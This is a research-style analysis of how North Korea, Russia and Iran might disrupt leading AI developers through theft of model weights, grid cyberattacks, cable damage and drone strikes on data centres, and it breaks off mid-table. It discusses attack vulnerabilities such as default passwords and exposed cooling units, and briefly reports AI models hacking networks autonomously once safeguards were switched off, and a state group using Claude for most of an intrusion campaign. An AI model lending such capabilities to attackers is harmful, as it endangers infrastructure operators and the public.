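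On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that the newspaper relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Hindustan Times carried the same finding in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026).

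Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outside reviewer could miss a good internal control as easily as a bad one. But Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its own August 2026 risk report, acknowledging that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025. Its safeguards were not designed to cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

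Two former US officials also criticised the laboratories' security in the *Financial Times*. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, said they were well below what it takes to stop a highly capable state such as China. Anne Neuberger said the laboratories could do much more and that governments should require it. RAND thanked Neuberger for contributing to its 2024 report, so her view is not a fully independent check on RAND's scale.

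### How far North Korea's hackers would get

North Korea has already carried out attacks of at least the kind that level 3 is meant to stop. Its hackers steal on a larger scale than any criminal syndicate, and its remote workers are insiders at the companies that employ them. Its operations probably reach the level 4 kind as well, because the government can support an operation for years and protect everyone involved from arrest at home. The $10 million in RAND's description is less than 0.2 percent of what the hackers took from Binance.

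That second judgment is uncertain for two reasons. First, nobody has published a RAND rating for Bybit or Binance, and beating a weak defence is little evidence of how the same hackers would do against a strong one. Second, stealing cryptocurrency is different from stealing model weights. Moving cryptocurrency takes a few approved transactions, and the thieves could finish in 20 minutes because they did not mind being noticed afterwards. Weights fill a very large file, and a laboratory can limit how fast data leaves its network and watch for unusual transfers.

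No public evidence shows that North Korea is at level 5, but it wouldn't need to be to steal a model if the laboratories are at level 3 or just below it. If North Korea has not stolen a frontier model, that is probably because it has had more attractive targets. This should not reassure a laboratory much, because North Korea's hackers could change targets long before the laboratory could raise its security by a level.

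### Holding a model and running it

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. If the model takes up 2.5 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the thief would need at least 32 chips just to hold it in memory.

Running the model in practice would take more than 32 chips. Together they have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves only 60 for everything besides the model itself. The chips also have to store intermediate results for each text the model is reading or writing, and these grow with the length of the text and the number of users. Servers for such chips commonly hold eight, so a more realistic minimum would be five servers with 40 chips.

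North Korea could probably manage this. Assuming smuggled chips cost $50,000 each, 40 would cost $2 million. The country would also need engineers who could get a stolen model working without its maker's software, but the remote workers suggest that it has capable programmers.

Speeding up AI research takes far more chips. The leading company in *AI 2027* has hundreds of thousands of copies of its model working at once. A 40-chip system can run many copies at the same time because they share one set of weights. If each system ran 100 copies, then 200,000 copies would need 2,000 systems, or 80,000 chips. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost $4 billion, which is more than the part of the Binance money that remained out of reach. The figure of 100 copies is a guess, and a different model or longer texts could make it several times higher or lower.

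Money might not be the main obstacle. Smugglers could plausibly get 40 chips into North Korea, but getting 80,000 in would be one of the largest smuggling operations ever, and the data centre would need roughly 100 megawatts of electricity day and night. The AI researchers would need still more chips for their experiments. North Korea could instead try to rent computing power abroad under false names. That might work for a few servers, but a cloud company would be much more likely to question a customer who wanted thousands.

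A successful theft would not make North Korea a competitor in the AI race. A hundred copies of a frontier model could still be very useful to its hackers, who make money through fraud and by exploiting flaws in other people's software.

### Why steal what you can download?

North Korea would need much the same chips to run a stolen model as to run one it downloaded legally, and the download carries no risk. The advantage of theft is the difference in quality between the stolen model and the best free one.

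That difference is fairly small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is, and the gap is wider for some skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, probably the skill that North Korea wants most.

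On these figures, a thief who stole the best public model would be only a few months ahead of people who download free ones. A RAND level 4 operation can take a year, and by then a free model might well have overtaken the one the thieves set out to steal. Theft makes more sense if the thief gains lasting access to a laboratory and can copy each new model as the laboratory finishes it.

Escaping safeguards is less of a reason to steal a closed model when open-weight models are available. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, and such models are easier to manipulate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

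Some of them have weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was comparable at hacking to Anthropic's own powerful Mythos models and had weak protections against misuse (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in making the model look dangerous. But if the finding is even roughly right, North Korea can already download much of what it might otherwise want to steal for hacking.

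### When stolen weights would still matter

A thief has much more reason to steal a model that a laboratory has not released. Raschka's three-month gap is measured against the best public models, and laboratories have stronger ones internally. If AI begins to speed up AI research, as it does in *AI 2027*, a laboratory might keep its best model to itself, and a few months' lead could mean a large difference in ability. An unreleased model may also have had less safety training than the version later released to customers.

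North Korea would get the most out of such a model by selling the weights to a state with more compute, and it could sell them to several buyers. China is the obvious buyer because it has the most compute after the United States, though its own hackers might already have the weights. Russia has more reason to buy but far fewer chips. For the American laboratory, a sale to China would be much worse than North Korea keeping the model, since a Chinese company could use it to help build the next model.

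North Korea could also publish the weights, which would require no chips. Any company with a large data centre could then run the model, and the laboratory's lead would shrink immediately. A partial precedent is the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole and published the company's internal files. Publishing a frontier model would destroy its resale value and invite retaliation, so North Korea would probably try to sell it first, or demand money to keep it secret. But publication best fits the idea of a spoiler, because it would damage the leader in AI without moving North Korea closer to winning.

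Some of what AI laboratories hold would be useful to North Korea even without the model weights. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that leading AI companies had recently made undisclosed discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief could steal a written description of such a method without the model that found it, though using the method might take a lot of computing power. Cryptocurrency depends on cryptography to prove ownership, so North Korea's hackers would have an immediate use for a method that broke that cryptography.

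## Russian attacks on power grids and undersea cables

A power cut stops an AI laboratory's work, unlike a theft, which leaves the laboratory with its model and chips. Russia's hacking of power grids is better documented than any other state's, and several European governments suspect it of being behind cuts to cables under the Baltic Sea. Some of the grid attacks caused outages that lasted only hours, and the others caused none.

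### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had broken into the companies' networks months earlier through emails with infected attachments and stolen passwords for the control systems. During the attack, they remotely switched off about 30 substations, wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connect substations to control rooms. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within one to six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

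The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for just over an hour. This time the malware sent commands directly to the grid equipment. The hackers also tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment, which suggests that they wanted to damage it and failed.

In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, over both attacks. Security researchers call their unit Sandworm. The charges name individuals and describe what each did, so this attribution is firmer than most, but none of the six has stood trial.

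### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms in Poland, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

The hackers used fairly simple methods. Each farm had a remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind it still had the manufacturer's default password. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers and deleted files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, intruders had been stealing data since at least the spring, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same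 people. Security software blocked the final attempt to wipe the plant's computers.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, stopped working for a time. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the hackers from a wind farm, through a grid operator's private mobile network, to a controller at the plant. The hackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Maintenance was under way that day, so staff at first blamed the contractor's engineers. Staff restored the equipment from backups, starting at about 7:30 while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

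Officials disagree about how close Poland came to a large blackout. The digital affairs minister said the country had narrowly avoided one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid, and its figure of half a million refers to heating customers. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* also refers to heating. The technical investigators examined the evidence directly and had no sanctions to justify, so their more modest account is probably more accurate, though losing heat in a Polish winter would still have been dangerous.

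The attribution to Russia is firm, but the attribution to a particular agency is less so. CERT Polska matched the hackers' servers and routers to a group often called Berserk Bear, which the FBI has linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group with moderate confidence. ESET suspected Sandworm, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*. In July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed Centre 16, and EEAS's *Cyber / Russia* reproduces the EU's statement. Since both groups work for the Russian state, the disagreement matters little to anyone preparing for the next attack.

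### Cables in the Baltic Sea

Ships have damaged a series of cables and a gas pipeline in the Baltic since October 2023, usually by dragging an anchor. The most serious break in an electricity link came on 25 December 2024, when the tanker Eagle S damaged the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia and several data cables. Finnish authorities associate the tanker with the fleet that evades sanctions on Russian oil. Estlink 2 was out of service until June 2025, but Estonia had no blackout because a second cable and its own power stations replaced the lost supply.

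It is still disputed whether anyone damaged the cables on purpose. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, but in October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the crew acted deliberately, because the damage had happened outside Finnish waters and the court had no jurisdiction. Swedish investigators could not establish intent in the case of the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese ship that passed over two data cables when they broke in November 2024. Crews sometimes lose control of anchors in bad weather, and cables break somewhere in the world every few days. The number of breaks near Russian ports in little more than a year looks suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than investigators have for the grid attacks.

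Broken undersea data cables would hardly affect the training of a large model, because the chips exchange data inside a site or over land, and most of the largest sites are in the United States. Customers in Europe might get slower answers from the model until traffic moved to other cables. One of the two cables that broke in November 2024 was working again after ten days.

### What a blackout would cost an AI laboratory

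The largest AI data centres now draw around one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Ordinary data centres have batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators that then take over. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused dozens of data centres to switch to backup within moments of one another. Backing up a whole gigawatt is expensive, since it would take about 400 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each. Some AI companies have built gas turbines on site, mainly because they could not get enough power from the grid. Others probably back up only cooling, storage and networks.

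A training run can resume after a sudden stop because the software regularly saves its progress. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Suppose a company has five equal sites and hackers black out one of them for six hours, as long as the longest outage in the 2015 attack. The chips there have no backup power. The site saves its progress every hour, so it loses half an hour of work on average, and engineers need two days to restart everything and replace what failed. In total, the site loses 54.5 hours, or about 2.3 days. The table compares this with the loss from damage to the large transformers that connect the site to the grid. The last column averages the loss across all five sites.

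| Damage at one site | Days lost at the site | Equivalent days lost by the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour blackout | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrecked transformers, with spares fitted in 30 days | 32 | 6 |
| Wrecked transformers, with replacements after 270 days | 272 | 54 |

The two-day restart is a guess, and it accounts for most of the time lost in the first row. If the restart took half a day, the site would lose less than a day. Either way, the blackout would hardly matter in a race where the leaders are months ahead. With a two-day restart, it would take about 200 such blackouts to delay the company by three months, roughly the lead of the best public models over the best open-weight one.

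The third row matters more, because 54 days is more than half of that lead. No hacker is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer, but damage of this kind is possible in principle. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. Shooting transformers is simpler. In April 2013, unidentified gunmen damaged 17 of them at the Metcalf substation in California, and repairs took 27 days. An attacker can also strike data centres directly, as Iran did to Amazon's in March 2026. In this example, keeping spare transformers saves an AI company 48 days.

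Losing a few days might matter more late in a race. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, the leading company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress, at the old rate, every week. If all its sites stopped for 2.3 days, it would lose nearly four months' worth. But its rivals would advance only as far as they could in those 2.3 days, and a slower rival would advance very little. A blackout would matter most if two companies were nearly level, or if a government needed a few more days to negotiate.

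### AI that can hack a network alone

The Polish attack took patient work by skilled people, and AI can now do much of it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

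Real attackers would have a harder time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally refuse such requests, and there was no security team to notice the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security company Irregular tests how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for its predecessor, but none in the top "Elite" category.

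Even so, progress in 2026 was very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. A later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That test is closer to an attack on a power station than Zero Energy is, because the hacker has to understand machinery as well as computers.

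OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and controls who uses it, so the more important question for Russia, North Korea and Iran is when they will be able to download a model as good. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry estimated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, anyone could have an equivalent by May or June 2027. The gap may not stay the same. AISI had measured it narrowing earlier in 2026, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps.

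GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison, can already help attackers exploit software flaws. Developers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and a hacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six releases of Firefox. The model produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed one click from the victim.

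At $168 a network, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Money has never held Russia back, but skilled hackers are scarce, and an AI could try many more targets at once. It might also recover better from small setbacks. In Poland, the hackers' partly automated attack skipped the rest of a network segment after failing at one address, and at the smaller plant they tried to reach some motor controls through the wrong port. A better hacker would probably have damaged more equipment, but the plant would still have had its backups, and the grid would have kept running without the wind farms.

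### How state hackers have used AI so far

The publicly reported uses of AI are less dramatic than the test results. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among government-backed hackers, mostly to research targets and write phishing messages. Russian groups used it much less. Google saw people working faster, but no new kinds of attack. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean remote workers who relied on Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs. Some apparently could not write code or professional English without it. In February 2026 Google reported that a North Korean group had used Gemini to profile people at defence and security companies.

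Russian hackers have also used AI in their malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber response team found a program that used an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen, to write the commands for collecting files from a victim's computer. The team linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a GRU group. The hackers reached the model through a public website, so they did not need their own chips to run it.

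The hackers in the Polish attack also appear to have used AI, though it didn't help them. At the manufacturer, they used a script that overwrites parts of each file. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it, partly because it contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The script's method looks faster than overwriting whole files but is much slower.

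The most autonomous operation that an AI laboratory has described was Chinese. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Claude sometimes made up passwords that did not work. Laboratories can report only what happens on their own models, so their reports miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, as a careful state hacker would.

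### Better models for defenders

Defenders can use AI too, and for now they can get better models than hackers who depend on free, open-weight ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond automatically. A wave of critical software flaws became public in October 2026, and Lambert (2026) guessed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it had brought more people and money into fixing them. If the best models find most of the serious flaws first, hackers using open-weight models that arrive half a year later will have fewer left to exploit.

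That only works if the owners install the fixes. Controllers at some of the Polish wind farms could check whether new software was genuine, but nobody had turned the feature on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect AI to help defence over time, but warn in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that the threat is changing within months.

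Basic competence among defenders still makes a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which the US cyber agency CISA got into the networks of a water utility and a government organisation. The utility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its own alerts. AISI's test included no defenders. An AI company would presumably respond more like the utility, but the substation that feeds its data centre belongs to another organisation, which may be less prepared.

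A guest commentator for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will depend on what people can still add, such as niche skills, insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical effects. Russia has ten years of practice at attacking grids, and North Korea has people employed by foreign technology companies. Iran has less of either and would probably gain more from a downloaded model, which would give it skills that Russia's hackers already have.

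## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026

Iran has less practice than Russia at attacking power grids, but in March 2026 its drones put several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres out of action. AWS is the division of Amazon that rents computing power and storage to banks, governments and other companies. The strikes are the closest real example of what a spoiler state might do to an AI company's buildings.

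### What the drones hit

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the same day. Iran responded with missiles and drones against the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

On 1 March an AWS data centre in the UAE caught fire after being hit by what AWS at first called only "objects". Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported. The next day AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another had landed near one in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a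 very large cloud provider.

AWS designed its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others can take over its work. If each of three zones were down one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons such as fires and power cuts, two or more would be down together on only about three days in 10,000.

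That calculation fails when someone attacks several zones at once. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of one another, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), so a single wave of drones can reach them all. The UAE region lost two of its three zones on 1 March, and the Bahrain region lost one. Many customers had planned to switch to another zone in the same region, but those plans failed because two zones were lost together, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

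Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers outside the Gulf noticed little, and software faults at AWS have caused much wider outages than the drones did.

Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The US military uses AWS, and several news organisations reported that it had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to identify targets in Iran. But an Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, so the drones may have hit little of military value.

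It is not certain that Iran aimed at the data centres. The explanation from Fars was about Bahrain, where the drone landed nearby, and not about the two UAE sites that took direct hits. On 9 March, Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire?* (2026) still described it as unclear whether the damage was deliberate or collateral. Two direct hits on one company's buildings in a day do look deliberate, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for them, but it could just as easily have claimed accidental hits.

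### Later strikes and slow repairs

Iran's later attacks on AWS were clearly deliberate. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple at the end of March, a day before an attack in Bahrain. Missiles hit a site of the telecoms company Batelco that houses AWS equipment (Kanchwala, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" the centre in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guard called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" companies, which is some evidence that it had no campaign against technology companies when the drones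 hit AWS a month earlier.

On 21 July the Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain (Aaj News, *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). This time the stated reason was an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

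The Guard had already claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre in April, so its claims are not very reliable. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 30, 2026* (2026) describes another false claim, about dead American officers and three destroyed F-35 fighters. But Bloomberg did find damage at two Amazon sites in satellite images, according to Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026). The images do not show how serious the damage was.

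On 3 March AWS reported progress on repairs at the UAE sites, but on 15 September it announced that it could not restore the data and services held only in one of the two UAE zones that went down on 1 March. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had restored their systems elsewhere from backups, but some data is permanently lost, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS is replacing the equipment and has not said when it will finish.

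The UAE zone is better evidence than Bahrain of what a few drones can do. The later strikes Iran announced were all in Bahrain, so the March drones probably caused the permanent loss in the UAE. Bahrain lost only one zone in March, because of a power problem, so the later missiles probably caused much of the damage there.

The war that led to these strikes has not ended. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April, after nearly forty days of fighting, according to CFR's *The U.S. and Iran Struck a Two-Week Truce. Now What?* (2026). In June they announced a memorandum to end the war, but fighting soon resumed, as Davenport (2026) describes in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The Jerusalem Post reported that President Trump declared the deal "over" on 7 July. The two sides had reached another truce by August, according to Al-Monitor's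 *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026).

On 20 November Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him, according to Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks could resume if Washington was serious. The same day, the commander of the Guard's navy said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed, with five or six ships a day getting through, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports both statements.

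### How much AI compute is in the Gulf

The drones interrupted ordinary cloud services (rented servers, file storage and databases). None of the reported disruption involved training a frontier model. AWS also rents out AI chips and may have had some at these sites, but most of the largest training sites are in the United States.

The Gulf probably has only a small share of the world's AI compute, since it falls within the 5 percent listed under "other" countries in the MUFG chart. If the chart is roughly right, destroying every AI chip in the Gulf would remove less than 5 percent of the world's total.

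Governments and companies in the region planned to change this. In May 2025, the UAE and its American partners announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, about five times the size of today's largest AI data centres. OpenAI was to take a fifth of it. Microsoft announced a $15 billion programme in the UAE, and Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi crown prince wants the state-backed company Humain to eventually handle 6 percent of the world's AI workloads. By comparison, the Gulf and most of the rest of the world together now have 5 percent of compute, although workloads and compute are not quite the same measure.

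The Abu Dhabi plan has stalled. OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war has given OpenAI a good reason to hesitate, but the company had already gone more than nine months without signing when the first drone hit, so money, chip exports or a change in its plans could account for part of the delay. The Gulf's main attractions, cheap energy and plenty of investment, remained after the strikes.

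Developers had seldom considered war when choosing sites for commercial data centres, according to Capacity. They planned for power failures, floods and earthquakes. The UAE is now considering putting data centres underground. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, suggested that companies building in the Middle East might need missile defence. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so developers have to buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves.

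A Gulf campus would also depend on undersea cables to reach customers elsewhere. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Kahn points out that the war endangered the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz at the same time. As in the Baltic, though, broken cables would do little to interrupt training.

If a company had a tenth of its compute in the Gulf and lost it for 198 days, the time from the March strikes to AWS's September announcement, it would lose the equivalent of about 20 days' work by all its chips. If half its compute were there, it would lose 99 days, slightly more than the leaders' three-month lead over the best open-weight model. So Iran could seriously damage a leading company's AI work only if that company put a large part of its chips within Iran's reach, which no company had done by March 2026.

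### Cheap drones and expensive buildings

A data centre is easy to find because it is very large, and hard to protect from the air because its fences, guards and cameras are there to keep out intruders. An attacker does not have to hit the computers to shut the site down. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site must continuously remove almost a gigawatt of heat. The cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, often near the backup generators. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that knocking out some of them can take a data centre offline.

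Moving the computers underground would protect them from small warheads, but the equipment that releases their heat would still be exposed. A drone that hit it would probably leave most of the chips intact, and the owner could replace the equipment in weeks or months if it kept spares. The AWS sites fared worse because they also had structural damage, fires and water damage.

The Iranian Shahed-136 is a slow attack drone with a warhead of about 50 kilograms. Most public estimates of its cost fall between $20,000 and $50,000. Russia paid about $193,000 each in a large order, according to leaked documents, but that was a sale price rather than a production cost. The number of drones Iran had to launch for each one that reached an AWS site is unknown. The table uses 100, which is meant to be generous to the defenders.

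| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One Shahed-type drone | $20,000–50,000 | Public estimates of production cost |
| 100 drones, for one hit | $2–5 million | The same estimates |
| Lost revenue from two small AWS regions over 198 days | About $470 million | Rough calculation from revenue in Haranas |
| A new AWS campus in Louisiana | $6 billion | Haranas |
| One gigawatt of AI data centre, with chips | $50–60 billion | Nvidia's chief executive, August 2025 |

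The revenue figure is the least reliable in the table. AWS was earning $169 billion a year by mid-2026 from 39 regions, or about $12 million per region per day. The calculation assumes that each Gulf region normally earns a tenth of that average and that both earned nothing for 198 days, which gives a loss of about $470 million. The true loss is probably smaller, because part of the UAE region survived and many customers moved to other AWS regions, where they still pay Amazon. Even $470 million would be less than 0.3 percent of AWS's annual revenue.

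The Louisiana campus is also much newer and probably much larger than the sites Iran hit, so its cost indicates what an attacker could destroy elsewhere, not what Amazon lost. Even with all these allowances, the drones needed for one hit cost less than a thousandth as much as the campus. Defence is also expensive, since a modern Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, at least 80 times as much as the drone it might have to shoot down. Guns and small interceptor drones are far cheaper, but they protect only a small area, so each campus would need its own.

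An attack that costs less than the damage it causes is not necessarily worthwhile. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and can absorb the loss of a few buildings. Iran also has to consider retaliation, which usually harms it far more than the expense of the drones. In March the strikes added little to that harm, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and had killed its leader.

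### Strikes in peacetime and on American soil

The March strikes are weak evidence about what Iran would do in peacetime, when a drone attack on Amazon could start a war with the United States that would hurt Iran far more than Amazon. Iran hit AWS sites in March, April and July, all during periods of fighting. A state that wanted to damage an American AI company in peacetime would be more likely to use hackers or saboteurs, whose work it could deny.

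Iran said it struck the data centres because of Amazon's support for the US military, assassinations of Iranians and the bombing at Darkhovin. None of these reasons concerns the AI race. The Institute for the Study of War says Iran attacked shipping and energy to raise the economic cost of the American campaign, and strikes on banks' computers would serve the same purpose. An attacker who mainly wanted to slow AI would have looked for a site that trains frontier models.

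In the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs, a similar Iranian strike, meant to slow American AI, helps bring about a treaty within a month. In reality, nine months of war and several strikes on data centres have produced no lasting agreement. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the strike in the scenario comes with Russian and Chinese nuclear threats, but the difference in outcomes suggests that drones alone would not have been enough to bring about the treaty.

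Iran may still have slowed AI slightly without intending to, if the strikes helped to delay the Abu Dhabi campus. The US military runs some of its AI on the same commercial clouds that serve banks and shops, so a country at war with the United States has a military reason to hit data centres, whatever it thinks about the AI race. This unintended effect could grow if the Pentagon comes to rely on a few very large AI sites, because an enemy would want to hit those sites, and doing so would also slow AI progress.

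Most of those sites would be in the United States, where Iranian drones cannot reach them. A Shahed can fly perhaps 2,000 kilometres. The UAE and Bahrain are only a few hundred kilometres from Iran, but Washington is about 10,000 kilometres from Tehran. Russia and North Korea have missiles that can cross that distance, but American officers would have only minutes to decide whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No government could fire a conventional missile at a data centre and count on them to recognise that it wasn't nuclear.

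Iran could instead smuggle small drones into the United States and launch them close to the target. Ukraine used this method against Russia in June 2025, when it launched 117 drones from trucks near air bases and damaged a number of long-range bombers. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and the drones needed only small warheads because aircraft full of fuel burn easily. Cooling units are tougher than parked aircraft, but they are out in the open, and an American data centre has much less protection than a Russian bomber base. The main deterrent would be American retaliation. After an attack inside the United States, Washington would probably be less willing to accept a truce than it has been after attacks on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf.

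## Arms and technology trade among Russia, North Korea and Iran

Iran invented the Shahed attack drone, but Russia now mass-produces it and has the better versions. Since 2022, Iran has sold Russia drones, North Korea has sold it shells and missiles and sent soldiers, and Russia has begun to send military technology in return. How each country could affect an AI race therefore depends partly on what it can get from the other two.

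Most of this trade serves the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf and has nothing to do with AI. Artillery shells, for example, would not slow down an American AI laboratory, even in large numbers. The table lists the goods that might matter more.

| Goods | Why they would matter in an AI race | Publicly known transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack drones | They could reach data centres despite jamming | Iranian drones to Russia (confirmed); Russian parts to Iran (according to US officials) |
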